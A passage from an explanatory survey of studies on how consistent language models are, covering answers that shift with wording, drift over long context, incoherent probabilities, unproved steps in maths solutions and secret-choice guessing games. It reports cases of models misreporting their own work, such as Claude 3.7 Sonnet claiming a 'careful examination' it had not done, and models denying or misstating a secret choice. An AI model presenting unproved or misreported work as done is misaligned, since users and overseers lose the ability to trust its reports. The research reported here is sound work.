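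The models' answers also depended on the format. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed when asked to write something like a blog post. The reverse never happened. About two thirds of the changes on economic questions moved the models to the right and one third to the left, so a general tendency to disagree in longer pieces may explain the pattern better than a change of politics. The multiple-choice answers were also forced by a prompt to pick an option "or I will lose my job". Without such pressure, the GPT models almost never picked one.

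Larger models were more consistent in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). The researchers used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages, and removed those they found too vague. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer. Their score is 0 when the probabilities never change and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options. Across related questions on the same topic, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 and human participants averaged 0.29. Both were more consistent on women's rights than on euthanasia.

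This comparison favours the models, because a model whose support falls from 55 to 45 per cent scores close to 0, while people could only pick an answer, so an equally slight change of mind could count as a complete reversal. Different answers within a topic also aren't always contradictory, since somebody may consider euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it. That explanation doesn't apply to paraphrases of the same question, and on those, too, the large models were about as consistent as people.

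Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five large models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of question format for a difference between cultures.

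Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Using a four-point scale with no neutral option, they too found that GPT-4o favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. These answers contradict each other, but GPT-4o ranked lives unequally only when the format prevented it from ranking them equally. The unequal rankings are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o would assume that lives have unequal worth when giving advice.

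### Newer tests of moral verdicts

Tests from 2026 support the view that rewording a prompt rarely changes a model's verdict, at least for larger models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both versions of a scenario in at least nine of ten pairs, though with so few pairs the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes switched sides on a motion when the prompt was reworded, but that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. GPT-3.5 may have been more consistent here than on the Political Compass because a parliamentary motion is more concrete than a general statement about sex or markets.

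A model that gives stable answers to paraphrases may still be unstable in other respects. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave political questionnaires to eight open models in 14 languages and found that the choice of language was a major influence on the results. It also warns against reading the smallest models' scores near the political centre as moderation, because those models failed to engage with the propositions.

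The largest of these tests, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 posts about everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. The researchers then changed surface details, such as the weather, or retold the story from a new point of view without the forum's vocabulary. On a smaller sample, they asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to the system prompt, where a company normally puts its own instructions.

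| Model | Three reruns not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after new point of view | Flips with explanation first | Flips with instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own on the models' verdicts, and the other changes clearly had a larger one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the flips after surface edits largely to random variation, because they occurred about as often as disagreement among three reruns. But three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the majority of three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a new run should differ from the majority only a third to two thirds as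 often as three runs disagree. The average rerun disagreement rate of 8.3 per cent would then explain flips in roughly 3 to 6 per cent of cases, compared with the 7.5 per cent observed.

Across all the edits to the stories, 58 per cent of verdict flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest changed only the other party's share of the blame. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one side, so verdicts were least stable in cases where people might also hesitate.

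A model may side with whichever party to a dispute tells the story. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model heard disputes from each side and agreed with both narrators in 45.3 per cent of cases. If both versions contain the same facts, the two verdicts cannot both be right. The researchers then trained the model on moral arguments that it scored itself. On hard dilemmas, reversing the order of the options now changed 6.6 per cent of its verdicts, down from 14.3 per cent. But it still sided with both narrators in 44.0 per cent of cases, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often than before. A model can thus become less sensitive to the order of options without applying its norms more evenly.

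Some high contradiction rates deserve little weight. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports rates of up to 78 per cent. At that maximum, seven of nine pairs of answers were contradictory. The answers came from three small models and were about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. The prompts were not paraphrases of one another. One contained the objection that lying breaks a universal duty, and another the objection that telling the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect her. Both ended "Is this morally correct?", so "this" meant lying in one prompt and telling the truth in the other.

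Nokhiz and colleagues also set a low bar for a conflict. In their worked example, one answer bases the verdict on motivations and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. They conclude that the two "do not completely align", which falls well short of a contradiction. Their example about library funding comes closer, because one answer makes sharing money evenly an obligation, while the other allows that favouring busy branches may be justified. But in the first prompt rural users had no alternative, and in the second busy branches would be overwhelmed, so the model may have applied the same norm to different facts.

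*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) draws on a task further removed from ethics, predicting which emoji goes with a tweet. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half the queries across five runs. These inconsistencies need not reflect conflicting values, since two emojis can suit the same tweet.

### Long debates and long books

A model may also change its answer after a long conversation or a lot of reading. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two opposing statements, gave them a task that filled the prompt with text, and then asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question (whether to help with a questionable request) for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical author and then answered questions on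 51 topics, such as gun control.

| Model and task | Changed its stated choice | Changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion by another model | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

After the debate, GPT-5 switched to the other statement on 54.7 per cent of questions. This rate doesn't measure how far its views moved. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, its position moved 29.2 points on average. The researchers had selected questions on which models disagreed, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

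The percentages include any changes that a plain rerun would have produced. Reruns of a two-way choice conflict at most half the time, so random variation cannot explain the 72.7 per cent under persuasion and probably does not explain the 54.7 per cent. It could in principle explain Grok 4's 27.2 per cent. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the reading mattered, because models' stated views tended to move towards the politics of the text. According to the abstract, Grok 4 read texts from the opposing side, but the full set was half conservative and half progressive.

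The action tasks test whether a model's actions change along with its answers. For political topics, Geng and colleagues gave the models simulated software tools. In one task, the model staffs a border checkpoint and must approve or deny a French business traveller whose documents are missing. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classified the political stance the decision reflected, counting a denial as support for stricter immigration controls.

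These tasks come closer to the definition of a background premise, since the model acts on a norm without being asked for its opinion. But a border officer might turn away a traveller without papers because the rules require it, whatever the officer thinks of immigration policy. After web research, GPT-5 also changed 9.9 per cent of its actions but only 1.7 per cent of its stated choices. Similar rates in other rows do not show that the same topics changed in both tests, so a user cannot rely on a model's stated view to predict what it will do.

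### When variation is reasonable

Models that change their answers may be responding reasonably to context. A person who changes their mind after reading a strong argument is being reasonable, and ten rounds of debate may well contain such an argument. A change counts as premise drift only if nothing relevant has changed. Geng and colleagues investigated this by deleting the sentences closest in meaning to each political topic. In a follow-up on ten topics with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 per cent of cases after reading the full text, and also in 90 per cent after reading it without the 200 most relevant sentences. They attribute the change to the broader framing of the text. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because a general argument for limited government can be a reason to oppose gun control without mentioning guns.

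It is often hard to tell whether a detail is relevant. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's cases, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, on the grounds that she was an adult who could decide for herself. The new sentence reveals his attitude, which could matter to a judgement of his character. But it doesn't change what he did, so if the question is whether he wronged her, the models switched norms without a good reason.

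The other defence is pluralism, the view that a model's answers may properly reflect more than one position where reasonable people disagree. Moore and colleagues note that a model meant to represent a population should sometimes change its answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* cautions against training models towards a single answer on whistleblowing, because cultures differ in how much they expect of friends and relatives. When four people judged 80 of the paper's cases, all four agreed on whether to report the crime in only 61 per cent of them.

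Pluralism can justify a mixture of answers, but neither it nor calibrated uncertainty explains why the mixture should depend on the order of the options. Even a steady mixture is little help to a user who sees only one sample. A single answer that sets out both norms serves that user better, and models can write one. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 replies that had not picked an option and found that 63 presented arguments for both sides.

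To tell whether a model changed its verdict for a reason or merely drifted, an experimenter needs to rerun the unchanged prompt as a baseline and have independent readers decide, before seeing the model's answers, whether each added detail justifies a different verdict. A second group of samples should receive the same amount of unrelated text, to check whether length alone has an effect. The experimenter can then change only the supposed reason. If a model prioritises safety and recommends reporting a colleague because he inspects lifts, changing "lifts" to "office chairs" should weaken its recommendation, but swapping which of the two men tells the story should not.

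## Unproven claims and open questions

When two samples presuppose opposite answers to an open question, at least one presupposes something false, but nobody can yet say which. An example is P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect that they can't (P ≠ NP), but the question was still open in late November 2026.

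### Stated conditions and silent assumptions

Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the shortest delivery route through any list of towns. One sample says that no fast program can always do this, and offers one that finds a fairly short route. Another offers a program it describes as both fast and exact. The first claim relies on P ≠ NP, while the second program can work as described only if P = NP, and almost certainly contains a mistake. Neither sample mentions the question of whether P = NP, so a user who saw only one would not learn that it depends on something unproved.

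As with the advice on inheritance in France and England, a model can avoid the contradiction by stating the condition. "Unless P = NP, no fast program can always find the shortest route" is a theorem, and it will remain true whether or not P = NP. A model can also state the conjecture as an assumption, as in "I'll assume that P ≠ NP and settle for an approximate route". The conjecture is still a background premise, but the user can see it and ask what would change without it.

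### Why the probabilities should add up to one

A model that is unsure about a claim may presuppose the claim in some samples and its negation in others, as the calibrated sampler does. The probabilities it assigns to the claim and its negation should still add up to 1, because exactly one of them is true.

A betting argument shows why the probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. Suppose a model gives P ≠ NP a probability of 0.8 and P = NP a probability of 0.3, and treats each figure as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. It will pay £1.10 for both tickets, but exactly one will pay out, so it is certain to lose 10p. If its probabilities were 0.7 and 0.2, somebody could buy both tickets from it for 90p, and it would again lose 10p. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

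In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by asking models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data, then computing the largest profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the answers. The method doesn't require knowing what happened, so it also works for unsettled questions. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

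One objection is that the laws of probability apply to a single set of beliefs, which two separate chats need not share. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) accepts that the laws alone don't force answers from separate chats to agree. It treats agreement as a requirement for reading the answers as reports of one state that doesn't depend on wording. If the answers disagree, either the model has an incoherent state or the answers don't report a single state.

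The size of the failure also depends on how the experimenter obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two methods on 480 pairs of statements and their negations, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B. With probabilities taken from the model's scores for the first token of its answer, each pair added up to about 0.74 on average, and two thirds of the pairs missed 1 by more than 0.1. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the average total was about 1.05, and only 11.9 per cent of pairs missed 1 by more than 0.1. But 70 per cent of the written answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that habitually writes one of these for "yes" and the other for "no" will usually produce pairs that add up to 1, however uncertain it ought to be. In 57 pairs, the model put a statement and its negation on the same side of 0.5.

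Making the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 does little for accuracy. A model that gives a false claim 0.9 and its negation 0.1 follows this rule but is badly wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports an experiment with forecasts from GPT-5.1 that often broke the rule. Adjusting them mathematically until every pair added up to 1 barely improved their Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). When GPT-5.1 was given the rules and its own forecasts to revise, the results were consistent but the score became 4 per cent worse.

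### Why estimates should not change predictably

Beliefs should also be coherent over time. If a model expects new evidence to raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now. Its current estimate should therefore equal the expected value of its later ones. This requirement is called the *martingale property*.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a conjecture that every whole number has a certain property. A computer is about to check the next million numbers. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the search finding a counterexample if the conjecture is false.

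- The search finds nothing with probability 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The model's estimate should then rise to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.
- It finds a counterexample with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The estimate should then fall to 0.

The expected later estimate is (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.6, the same as the present one. This holds for any evidence *e*, because multiplying the probability of each result by the probability of A given that result, then adding up, just divides A into cases:

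P(A) = Σ P(*e*) × P(A | *e*)

The average change has to be zero, but the direction of an update can still be quite predictable, as in the example, where a rise is four times as likely as a fall. Some accounts overstate this requirement, including Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), who write in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that the direction must be unpredictable.

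Standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1, even before anyone has proved it, so a reasoner who gives an unproved theorem 0.6 does not meet its standard. The two requirements here are less demanding, and a reasoner with limited time can still try to meet them.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on medical diagnosis. They asked models, including GPT-5, for the probability that a patient had a condition. They then asked for the probability given each possible value of one more fact about the patient, and for how likely each value was. The weighted average usually differed from the first estimate by much more than it did for a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. No model was consistently best, and models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well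 on this test.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's starting confidence predicted how its confidence would change during a chain of thought. Another model, usually GPT-4o, rated how confident the reasoning sounded at successive points. Higher starting confidence predicted a larger rise in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The subjects were forecasts, disputed opinions and reviews of scientific papers. The effect was usually small. For DeepSeek V3 on disputed opinions, a starting confidence 10 percentage points higher predicted a change about 1.2 points higher per step. He and colleagues call this *belief entrenchment*, because the models' reasoning tended to strengthen their first view.

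Akke and colleagues found that five newer models overreacted to results from simulated chemistry and biology experiments, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. The models' estimates tended to move too far from their starting points. Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the earlier test. If a rating of the starting confidence is too high by chance, the next change will look more like a fall than it is, so noise can make a rational system appear to overreact. This flaw can't easily explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because it would make models look less entrenched. Models may well become entrenched when they only reason and overreact when they receive new data.

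### Drift when a model keeps answering

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale property to repeated answers. They told a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one continuous text, so each new answer followed all the earlier ones. Because the possible answers were single letters, the researchers could read each letter's exact probability at every step.

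The model's own answers may change the probabilities of its later answers, but not on average. Suppose its first answer is A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise. Its second answer could then be A with probability 0.8 after an A and 0.3 after a B, because the average is still (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.6. If the probability after a B were also 0.8, the average would rise to 0.8 without any new information about the question.

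With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period of some statistical simulations. Starting the text with five answers drawn from separate runs removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the probabilities settle because a short record of earlier answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty.

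They also describe the settled probabilities as the model's "true" belief state, which is harder to accept. On one set of common-sense questions, the settled answers were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the model answered directly. Accuracy returned to 78 per cent when the text began with the five separate answers. If the settled state were what the model believed, it would be odd for its direct answers to be much more accurate. The model may instead settle because it copies the pattern of letters already in the text. The researchers also point out that steady averages are only a necessary condition for the martingale property. Moreover, a model can settle on a wrong answer.

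The drift occurs within one text, so asking a question again in the same chat is a different test from asking it again in a new chat.

### Betting against a stated probability

A stated probability should also guide what a model does. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether it does, using 366 open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They asked seven models for the probability of each event. Separately, they gave each model $100, showed it a market price and told it to bet according to its own estimate.

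One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market put the probability at 0.454. A model that estimates 0.554 should bet on yes. To make its money grow as fast as possible over many bets, it should stake (0.554 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.183 of that money, or $18.30 of every $100. A model that estimates 0.3 should bet on no.

No model, in any version of the test, bet more than 79 per cent of the time on the side that its stated probability favoured. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against their stated probabilities more than half the time. The bets were fairly stable. When the researchers changed the betting goal from maximum expected winnings to long-run growth, the directions of a model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 85 to 90 per cent. All the models except the small Gemma 2 9B were also able to bet correctly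 on a fair coin, choosing the right side every time when the market price for heads was 0.25 or 0.75.

A model might reasonably move its estimate part of the way towards the market price after seeing it, which would make its bet smaller but would not put it on the other side. The prompt is a more serious concern. The published example of the Metaculus prompt included only a bet on yes. A model that followed this example too closely would bet on yes, against its own estimate, whenever that estimate was below the market price. The coin test would not reveal this problem, because its prompt included one example of a bet on yes and one of a bet on no.

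Pal and colleagues also tested how models revised their estimates, using 767 patient records. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had been diagnosed with diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, then again after seeing the rest. It also estimated how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. Together with the first probability, these estimates determine what the revised probability should be. The typical gap between the calculated and actual revised probabilities was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first one.

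Newer models are better at acting on their probabilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models three versions of a choice in which they should act if the probability of an event is above one third: a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, an explicit instruction to use that threshold, and a statement that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was described as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. The tasks covered kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social-science experiments, so they don't show how the models would bet on an open mathematical question.

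### Unproved steps in mathematical answers

A proof can depend on a single unstated assumption. Besides their reversed-question experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues examined how six models from 2024 and early 2025 solved problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with a correct final answer. A language model then identified the steps each answer depended on and flagged any that clearly did not follow from what came before, without the solution stating the gap. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

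| Model | Correct answers | Of these, with an illogical shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (18.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 (1.2%) |

The published rates for the other two models, both from Alibaba, are 8.7 and 2.4 per cent. These rates are probably wrong, because they match the counts of shortcuts only if each count is divided by the other model's number of correct answers. The results also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, flagged 24 of the 69 correct answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

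The clearest example comes from an extra test on the December 2024 competition, held after the models' training data ended. The problem is to find every positive whole number *n* for which there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that

2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

For *n* = 1 there are solutions, such as *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, since 6 + 6 = 12. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave *c* as 2, although its arithmetic used 3.) For *n* = 2, Claude tried *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, which makes the left side 2 + 12 = 14. Then *c*² would have to be 3.5, which is impossible if *c* is a whole number. Claude then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had shown there were no solutions for *n* ≥ 2, and answered that only *n* = 1 works.

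The answer is correct, but the failed attempt rules out only one choice of *a* and *b*. A proof for *n* = 2 takes a little more work:

1. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. So 2*a*² leaves 0 or 2, and 4*c*² leaves 0 or 1.
2. Since 3*b*² is a multiple of 3, 2*a*² and 4*c*² must leave the same remainder. That remainder can only be 0, so *a* and *c* are multiples of 3.
3. Then 2*a*² and 4*c*² are multiples of 9. So 3*b*² is too, and *b* is also a multiple of 3.
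4. Dividing *a*, *b* and *c* by 3 therefore gives a smaller solution, to which the same argument applies. Positive whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever, so there was no solution to begin with.

For *n* of 3 or more, a similar argument shows that *a*, *b* and *c* must all be even, but that argument fails for *n* = 2. Claude covered both cases in one sentence without proving either, although they need different proofs.

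In a new chat, the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the solution and asked whether this step made an obviously invalid deduction, and it said yes. The first sample relies on the solution having proved the claim, which the second denies. They don't disagree about the equation itself, since an unproved claim can still be true.

Claude judged its own solutions to the main set of problems in the same way. It called at least one step clearly illogical in all 13 solutions with a confirmed shortcut, but also in 40 of the other 56. The results for individual steps are better evidence. Claude rejected 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts but only 88 of the other 1,240 steps (7 per cent), so it could usually recognise these errors when asked to look for them. The judging prompt helped, because its example of an invalid deduction was a claim to have considered all cases after checking only a few.

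The researchers also tested whether the shortcuts recurred by drawing two new solutions from Claude for each of the 13 problems. Of these 26 solutions, 17 (65 per cent) contained a shortcut. They compare this with the baseline of 18.8 per cent and conclude that the shortcuts arise consistently on certain problems. However, the baseline counts only solutions with correct answers, while the 65 per cent includes wrong ones. Of the 13 new solutions with correct answers, 5 (38 per cent) contained a shortcut. That is about twice the baseline, but with so few solutions the difference could be due to chance. The pattern is stronger among the 13 solutions with wrong answers, 12 of which contained a shortcut.

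## Whether a premise exists before the answer is written

Suppose one sample assumes that a user lives in France and another assumes that the user lives in Belgium. The model might have chosen a country before it began to write, or only when it reached a sentence that needed one. A *commitment* is a particular choice already fixed in the model's text or state (everything it has computed from the text so far) before the model reports it. A model that would write "France" in 60 per cent of samples has only a preference for France, which is weaker than a commitment.

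A model's answer about when it adopted a background premise is hard to check. Researchers have instead used guessing games, in which the model is supposed to choose something, keep it secret and answer questions about it.

### An object that nobody picked

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a language model asked to think of an object does not pick one. It writes each answer to fit the earlier ones, and each answer leaves fewer objects that fit them all. They describe these objects as being "in superposition", a quantum physics metaphor for possibilities that all remain open. If the user gives up, the model names an object that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object, which would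 not happen if it had picked one at the start and named it truthfully.

*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) turned this into a classroom exercise. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash had said that its object was man-made. Asked 16 times from that same point whether the object was relatively small, it said yes 14 times and no twice. The game that continued from a yes ended at a lamp, and one that continued from a no ended at a car. In the game that ended at a car, the model also said that the object had four wheels and transported people, which rules out a lamp. The split alone is weak evidence, since people could disagree about whether a lamp is small.

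Shanahan and his co-authors extend this view to the characters a model plays. A request for help with a will, for example, might suit an English solicitor or a French notary, and the model need not settle on either until it writes something only one of them would say. They were describing base models and took no position on whether the characters exist as separate representations inside the model. Further training gives a chat model a more definite character, but it does not supply the user's location.

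### Adding up the "Yes" answers

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to *n*, added a standard reply saying that it had done so, and then asked whether the number was *i*. The test doesn't require the model to reveal its number at the end. They ran 200 trials for each value of *i*.

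Suppose a player has picked a number *X* before hearing the question, and answers honestly. The player says yes to *i* exactly when *X* = *i*, so the probability of a yes to *i* is the probability of having picked *i*. Adding over all the numbers gives

Σᵢ P(Yes to *i*) = Σᵢ P(*X* = *i*) = 1

Someone who picks 7 in 60 per cent of games and 3 in the rest will say yes to 7 with probability 0.6, to 3 with probability 0.4, and never to any other number, so these probabilities sum to 1. For most of the 17 models, the sum was far from 1.

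| Model | Sum for the numbers 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 | 0 |
| Four models, including o4-mini | Under 0.05 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

A sum of 0 means that the model denied having picked any of the numbers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely each guess was to be right. Each guess has a nine in ten chance of being wrong, so a model that always gives the likelier answer will always answer no. A model that had picked 7 and then denied it would also score 0, so the result shows that the model either made no choice or misreported the one it made.

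A sum near 1 also doesn't prove that the model made a choice. A system could roll a ten-sided die after every question and say yes if it shows a 1. Its probabilities of saying yes to ten numbers would add up to 10 × 0.1 = 1, but it would never have picked a number. The result for GPT-4o looks like a similar coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3, 1.6 for 1 to 5, and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

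The individual answers are more informative than their sum. The reply before the question was standard, so all trials with the same range had the same text up to that point. If that text had fixed a number, an honest model would have said yes to that number in every trial and no to all others. GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, the figure for 7 rose to 89.5 per cent. That is closer to what a fixed number would produce, but a low temperature exaggerates any preference, and the model may just tend to agree when somebody guesses 7.

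### Contradictions in a long game

The same researchers had two models play a longer game, with up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with familiar ones. A model might answer that its object is heavier than an elephant, and later that it is lighter than a cat. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o did so in 173 of 200, after about 75.

Huang and colleagues attribute these contradictions to the model not having chosen an object. Choosing one would let a player answer each question with a single comparison. Otherwise, the player has to check each answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

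Their own control experiment makes this explanation doubtful. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, the share of games it finished without a contradiction rose only from 13.5 to 21 per cent. When they also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, the share was still only 27.5 per cent. Not having chosen an object may contribute to the contradictions, but GPT-4o was also bad at making hundreds of comparisons in one conversation.

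### Drifting targets and identical states

A model can also play a guessing game without visibly contradicting itself while the object it would name keeps changing. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one secretly. A second model asked yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers asked the first model which item it had selected, using a copy of the conversation so that the question did not affect the main game.

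GPT-4o's reported choice of target changed in 43 per cent of turns with numbers and 23 per cent with named things, although another model checked its answers and found no contradictions in them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported choice changed in 100 per cent of turns with numbers and 12 per cent with named things. Both models ran at temperature 0. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model's internal belief about its target drifts during the game.

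Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there may have been no target to drift from. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, so its state depends only on the text it has processed (apart from the small rounding differences described earlier).
2. Suppose the user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". If it obeys, every game has the same text at this point, and so the same state.
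3. Later the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers 3 in one game and 7 in another.
4. The earlier states were identical, so they cannot have contained 3 in one game and 7 in the other. The difference arose later.

Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it. The question "Which number did you choose?" presupposes that the model chose one, and the model answers as if it had, much as it might accept a question's false premise that the Sphinx stands east of the Nile. Setting the temperature to 0 does not solve this, because asking the question adds text, which changes the model's state. In the test by Luo and colleagues, each question also came after a different amount of conversation, so the answer could change without any earlier choice having changed.

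Shkolnikov tested this on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with ten numbered options.

| What the text contained before the question | The model's later report |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly | Spread across the ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was option 8 | About 99.9% of the probability on option 8 |
| A choice sampled from the model and then recorded | Matched the recorded choice in about 99% of branches |

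Drift fell almost to zero when the text contained a secret choice, so the models could keep to a choice once it was in the text. Similarly, after sampling had settled a choice, the models explained it, even though no reason for it had existed beforehand.

The argument applies only to runs with identical text. In this experiment, software wrote "DONE" and the yes-or-no answers, but in an ordinary chat one reply might be "Got it!" and another "I have one in mind", which could lead to different states. The argument also doesn't rule out the model making the same choice in every run, such as always settling on 7. The spread of later answers makes that unlikely here, though a state could contain a choice that the question doesn't reveal.

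A model's state can contain information about words it has not yet written. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined 23 open models and found that when a model writes a rhyming couplet, its state at the end of the first line often already carries signs of the coming rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the internal features related to rhyme. In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling did, but in the smallest models it did not. Shkolnikov's argument is compatible with such planning, since the same text would produce the same plan.

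### Secrets that the model writes down

Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a model could stick to one object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues prove that a hidden record of some kind is necessary. In hangman, the host picks a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the visible text fits both *cat* and *car*, and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the word is *cat* and no if it is *car*. A model that has only the visible text is in the same state in both cases, so it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly in both.

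Baldelli and colleagues state their theorem more broadly than this argument supports. A model that chooses *cat* as its secret word in every game would be consistent without any record, because the word would come from its weights. The proof applies only to secrets that can differ between games with the same text.

They also tested four open models in 50 games each. After four turns, they copied the conversation, asked one copy to reveal its word, and asked the other copies about each of five candidates, including the revealed word. A consistent model should say yes only to the word it revealed. When the software discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, as many chat services do, the models were consistent in 2 to 12 per cent of games. When it kept the reasoning, the rate rose to 82 to 98 per cent.

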